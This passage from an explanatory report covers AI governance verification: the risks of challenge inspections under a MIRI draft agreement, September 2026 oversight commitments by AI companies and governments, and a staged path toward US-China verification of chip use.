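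Treating refusal as proof would be especially dangerous under the MIRI draft. The draft lets a party attack AI hardware if there is "credible evidence" of a banned project and less drastic measures have failed or would take too long. A mistaken suspicion followed by a refusal could then lead to war. The attacks on Iran also suggest that force can leave inspectors knowing less than they did before.

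### The commitments of 2026

AI companies and governments made several promises about oversight in September 2026, but none gave anyone the right to search for undeclared compute. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

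Embedded evaluators could learn much more about a company's models than a visiting inspector could. They might also notice if large numbers of chips disappeared from its records. But they would work at a known developer with its permission, and could not ask to see someone else's warehouse.

On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing. The accord is voluntary, and a company that refused an auditor would break no law.

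Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the American government announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Either government could use the channel to ask about a suspicious building in the other's country, but neither has promised to allow access to such buildings.

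Scher and colleagues expect any agreement like theirs to develop in stages. The United States and China would start with joint declarations and limited information sharing, then set up secure channels between officials. In the third stage, they would test ways to check how chips are used, and in the fourth they would adopt the full agreement, including challenge inspections. The dialogue announced in September belongs to the first two stages.
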